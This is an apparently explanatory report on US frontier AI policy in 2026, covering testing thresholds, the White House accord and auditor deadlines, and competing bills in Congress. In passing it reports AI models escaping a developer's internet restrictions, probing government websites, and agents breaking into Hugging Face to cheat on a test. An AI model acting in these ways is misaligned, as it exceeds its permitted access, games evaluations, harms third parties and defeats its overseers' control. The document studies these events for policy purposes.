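The range of risks covered has shrunk most. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would never become a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements if the developer was willing. Biden's White House had also told developers to report tests of whether a model could copy itself, but the June order contains nothing similar.

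The new threshold is better designed in one way, because the NSA measures the dangerous ability directly, whereas computing power is only a rough guide to danger, as California's working group concluded. A model that was cheap to train but very good at hacking could therefore be covered, unless the exemption for open models applied. The drawback is that a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks.

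The new system is clearly less open than the old one, whose rules anyone could read. In June the White House also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, citing national security, according to Mahasenan (2026), *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*.

### Is it stronger or narrower?

The new system is arguably stronger because officials can now test models themselves, with help from an agency that knows a great deal about hacking. Under Biden's order, they saw only companies' own results. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the voluntary reviews to become standard practice, because a company that sits out while its rivals take part may look reckless. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, add that such a company may also struggle to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

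The events of June strengthen this argument. Biden's government never took a frontier model off the market, while Trump's did so within days of the model's release. But the government used export law to do this, not the testing system, and it had no published criteria. Export law is also poorly suited to domestic threats, because it restricts foreigners and not American criminals. The ban removed the models for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

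Some critics think the system is too narrow. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* found that, judging by the leaks, the framework did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. Londoño likewise asks how the public will know that a model has no serious problems of misalignment or loss of control. The July disclosures had exposed these problems. They are also hard to catch in a review just before release, because the models involved had entered other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them. The old duty might have helped a little more, since it covered models in training and required companies to report how they secured them.

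Ropes & Gray also warn that foreign developers may not want to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem unlikely to do so. The system could therefore examine American models closely and miss the Chinese open models that anyone can download.

Each case is right about different risks. By August 2026, American officials probably knew more about new models' hacking abilities than they had under Biden. For biological weapons and loss of control, they had no mandatory source of information and depended on CAISI's voluntary agreements. Like the old system, the new one rests on an executive order, so it is just as easy to abolish.

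The return to testing fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory better than Lindblom's. A startling new model drew the president's attention, and policy moved further in two months than in the previous year. But when the Commerce Department needed Fable 5's new safeguards checked in June, it could turn to an existing body, CAISI, which Biden's officials had set up.

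## The White House accord and the bills in Congress, September to December 2026

The breaches of summer 2026 shifted the American debate from hackers misusing AI to developers losing control of it. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called on the industry to slow down. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame et al., *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier in the month, responded on September 29 with a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies. Congress had been discussing binding rules since June but had passed none by early December.

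### What the six companies signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company should have:

1. internal controls on its frontier models;
2. a team of its own that checks those controls;
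3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent board committee that reviews the findings.

OpenAI's breach of 20 September, when a model in training got past the company's internet restrictions, illustrates how this might work. The restrictions were the first layer. An internal team should have attacked them to look for gaps, an auditor should have asked for proof that the team had done so, and the board committee could have ordered repairs after reading the auditor's report. Each layer can catch mistakes in the one before it. But the company hires the auditor and the committee is part of its board, so nobody outside the company gains the power to stop a training run or a release.

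Internal teams also need managers who listen to them. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had warned of poor supervision of model tests, and that executives had set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the following days, and that one of them said they believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

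Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who had campaigned against the first draft of the June order on voluntary reviews, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is consistent with both views because it also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

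### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

The accord set no dates. In early October the White House announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The report is to cover more risks than the August testing framework, which covered only hacking. The Force also asked Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

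On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
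| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The order is slightly odd because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may have little to review in January, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

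The commitments are still voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks a public promise but faces no penalty. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could use export controls against a developer, but it would struggle to justify doing so because a company had failed to hire an auditor. California's SB 53 could more plausibly be used to enforce the commitments. A large developer that put its promise to hire an auditor in its published safety framework would have to keep it or risk a fine of up to $1 million, though a cautious company could avoid this by leaving the promise out.

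The deadlines still improve on the accord, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. They probably require the least of OpenAI, which had already let four outside organisations begin assessing its models from within, and of Anthropic, which had promised outside evaluators similar access.

### Whether auditors can do the work

Auditors can already check whether a company did what it said it would. They can ask for records of the tests it promised, see whether its monitoring was switched on, and interview the staff who run it. Such an audit might have found before the summer that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run in which a model used tools.

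Judging whether a model is safe enough is much harder. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards shared across their profession, but AI auditors have no comparable standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the most important requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, relied on methods that "do not yet exist". Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether it should go on sale, without either breaking a professional rule.

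The audits also involve a conflict of interest, because a company can choose among auditors and will prefer one it expects to be reasonable. The first audits are therefore likely to be useful checks on whether companies follow their own procedures, but much weaker evidence that their models are safe.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

By 4 June, Congress had a serious bill to discuss, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal override of state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had motivated her. Their discussion draft ran to 269 pages and had three sponsors from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

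The draft relied on public disclosure and on audits of developers by independent verification organisations. It would also have given CAISI a statutory basis. In return, it would have overridden for three years state laws on how developers train, evaluate and release frontier models, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out that this clause could have covered the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

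This was a better offer to the states than the ten-year moratorium of 2025, which came with no federal safety rules. LawAI wanted Congress to legislate as soon as possible and treated the draft as something to improve. But the states would have given up laws already in force for a federal system that did not yet exist. The White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

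On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill devoted to frontier models, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It kept the audits and incident reports, and varied the requirements by developer size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The same day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a proposal by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

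House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Senate Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it as early as the following week.

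The terms were surprisingly strong for a Republican Senate. Developers would have had a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could have challenged that decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed a fairly similar combination in SB 1047 two years earlier. Unlike SB 1047, the Senate bill would also have overridden state laws.

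The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The risks were another possible point of disagreement, since Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, while the summer's incidents had involved hacking and loss of control. By 9 October a deal seemed far off.

In September Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Senate's usual fast-track procedure requires every senator's consent, so one objection is enough to stop it, and the blocked attempts don't show how a majority would have voted. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

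### Anthropic's draft and the November elections

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October. It would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have had 72 hours to report such a risk, and developers could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives these details and adds that the draft would have overridden some state laws.

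The word "imminent" matters because a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might be extremely dangerous without posing an imminent risk, since the novice would still need months in a laboratory. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

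That last claim assumes that the Commerce Department acted lawfully when it forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, which no court has decided. Anthropic also had some reason to want a written threshold, since its models had been banned without published criteria. But a high threshold is only one way to prevent arbitrary decisions. Published criteria and a right of appeal, as in the Senate talks, would also prevent them, without requiring officials to wait until a disaster was close. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

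The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed much AI regulation, had started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It reported no new donations in the last quarter before the vote, while funds that favoured safety rules had become a major source of money. Before the elections, some Democrats had feared that Republicans would use the weeks before the handover to push through their preferred bill.

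### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals by 4 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

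| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Federal safety standards | Binding | Approval required for each advanced model | None that bind |
| Release | Commerce secretary can block it | Forbidden until approved | Government can block a dangerous model |
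| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The choice between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until officials license it, while the other two bills let it go on sale unless officials block it. Licensing is safer if officials are likely to miss dangers, but it also means that every delay by the regulator holds up the developer.

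Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for business. But they would need far more money than CAISI's current $10 million a year, because SAFE would place them inside the developers to test models before the companies' own staff used them. Several of the summer's worst incidents happened before release, so testing that early would be valuable. Private organisations could expand faster but would face the same conflict of interest as the accord's auditors.

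SAFE also goes furthest on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company to cheat on a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had told the agent to do it. SAFE would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

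SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, the rate in the UN panel's report, agents would by then handle tasks roughly six to 23 times as long as when the law passed. But a regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, so with a shorter delay the law might take effect before anyone was ready to enforce it. Staggered dates, with incident reports due first, would avoid some of this problem.

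Hashim and colleagues call the disappearance of preemption a "remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable. The shift is real, since the June draft, the Senate talks and Anthropic's draft had all included some override of state law. But Democrats, who had always been less keen on preemption, wrote most of the December proposals, which may explain part of the change. Better evidence comes from Maloy, a Utah Republican, who said that SAFE "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

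None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto anything Democrats passed alone, and Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte.

### Whether a release needs government approval

According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That is true of some releases, but the government has less power over the rest than this claim implies.

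In December 2026, no federal law required developers to get government approval before releasing an AI model. Trump's June order ruled out its use for mandatory preclearance, and the testing framework that followed in August was also voluntary (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The accord added auditors and committees but no government veto. OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing its own safety concerns.

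The leading American developers have faced stricter constraints in practice than in law, as the government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June showed. After that, releasing a model that was very good at hacking without talking to officials first would have been reckless. It is less clear whether officials could have stopped a company that refused, because the department lifted its June controls before any court ruled on them.

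This informal power does not cover Chinese open models, and it gives developers little guidance about what would lead officials to object. In August, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A licensing statute would require approval for every covered model and give developers written criteria and a decision they could challenge.

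### Self-policing or a statute

The best argument for light regulation is that nobody yet knows how to write the right rules. If methods for testing severe risks don't exist, a law that prescribes tests now could force companies to spend money on poor ones and delay better ones. Voluntary commitments are also quicker. The six companies accepted their first deadlines with four weeks' notice, whereas most of SAFE would start a year and a half after Congress passed it. Trump also made an economic argument, promising in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

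Supporters of a statute answer that companies have already had a chance to regulate themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He also wanted independent monitors inside every developer, including those that would never volunteer to have them.

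A lawsuit in September showed another problem with relying on voluntary action. Four subscribers to AI services accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit may well fail, but competitors that agree to limit output risk this kind of claim. The companies would not need an agreement if a statute required each of them to slow down or pass a test.

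The two sides are partly talking about different things. Uncertainty about testing is a good reason to keep detailed safety thresholds out of law, but a poor one for letting companies decide whether to report incidents or give auditors access. Congress can require a developer to report a break-in without knowing how to measure the risk of another. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this position, since it requires outside checks but sets no binding safety standards.

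Public opinion seems to favour doing more. Hashim and colleagues report that Transformer's poll on the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The poll doesn't show whether voters would choose licensing over audits or accept slower economic growth for a slowdown. In California in 2024, support for SB 1047 varied by 49 points depending on how the question was worded. Politicians in both parties have nevertheless noticed the public mood. In essays for Transformer, Trahan argued that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to give voters guardrails, and the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran urged his party to offer safeguards that still let America move fast.
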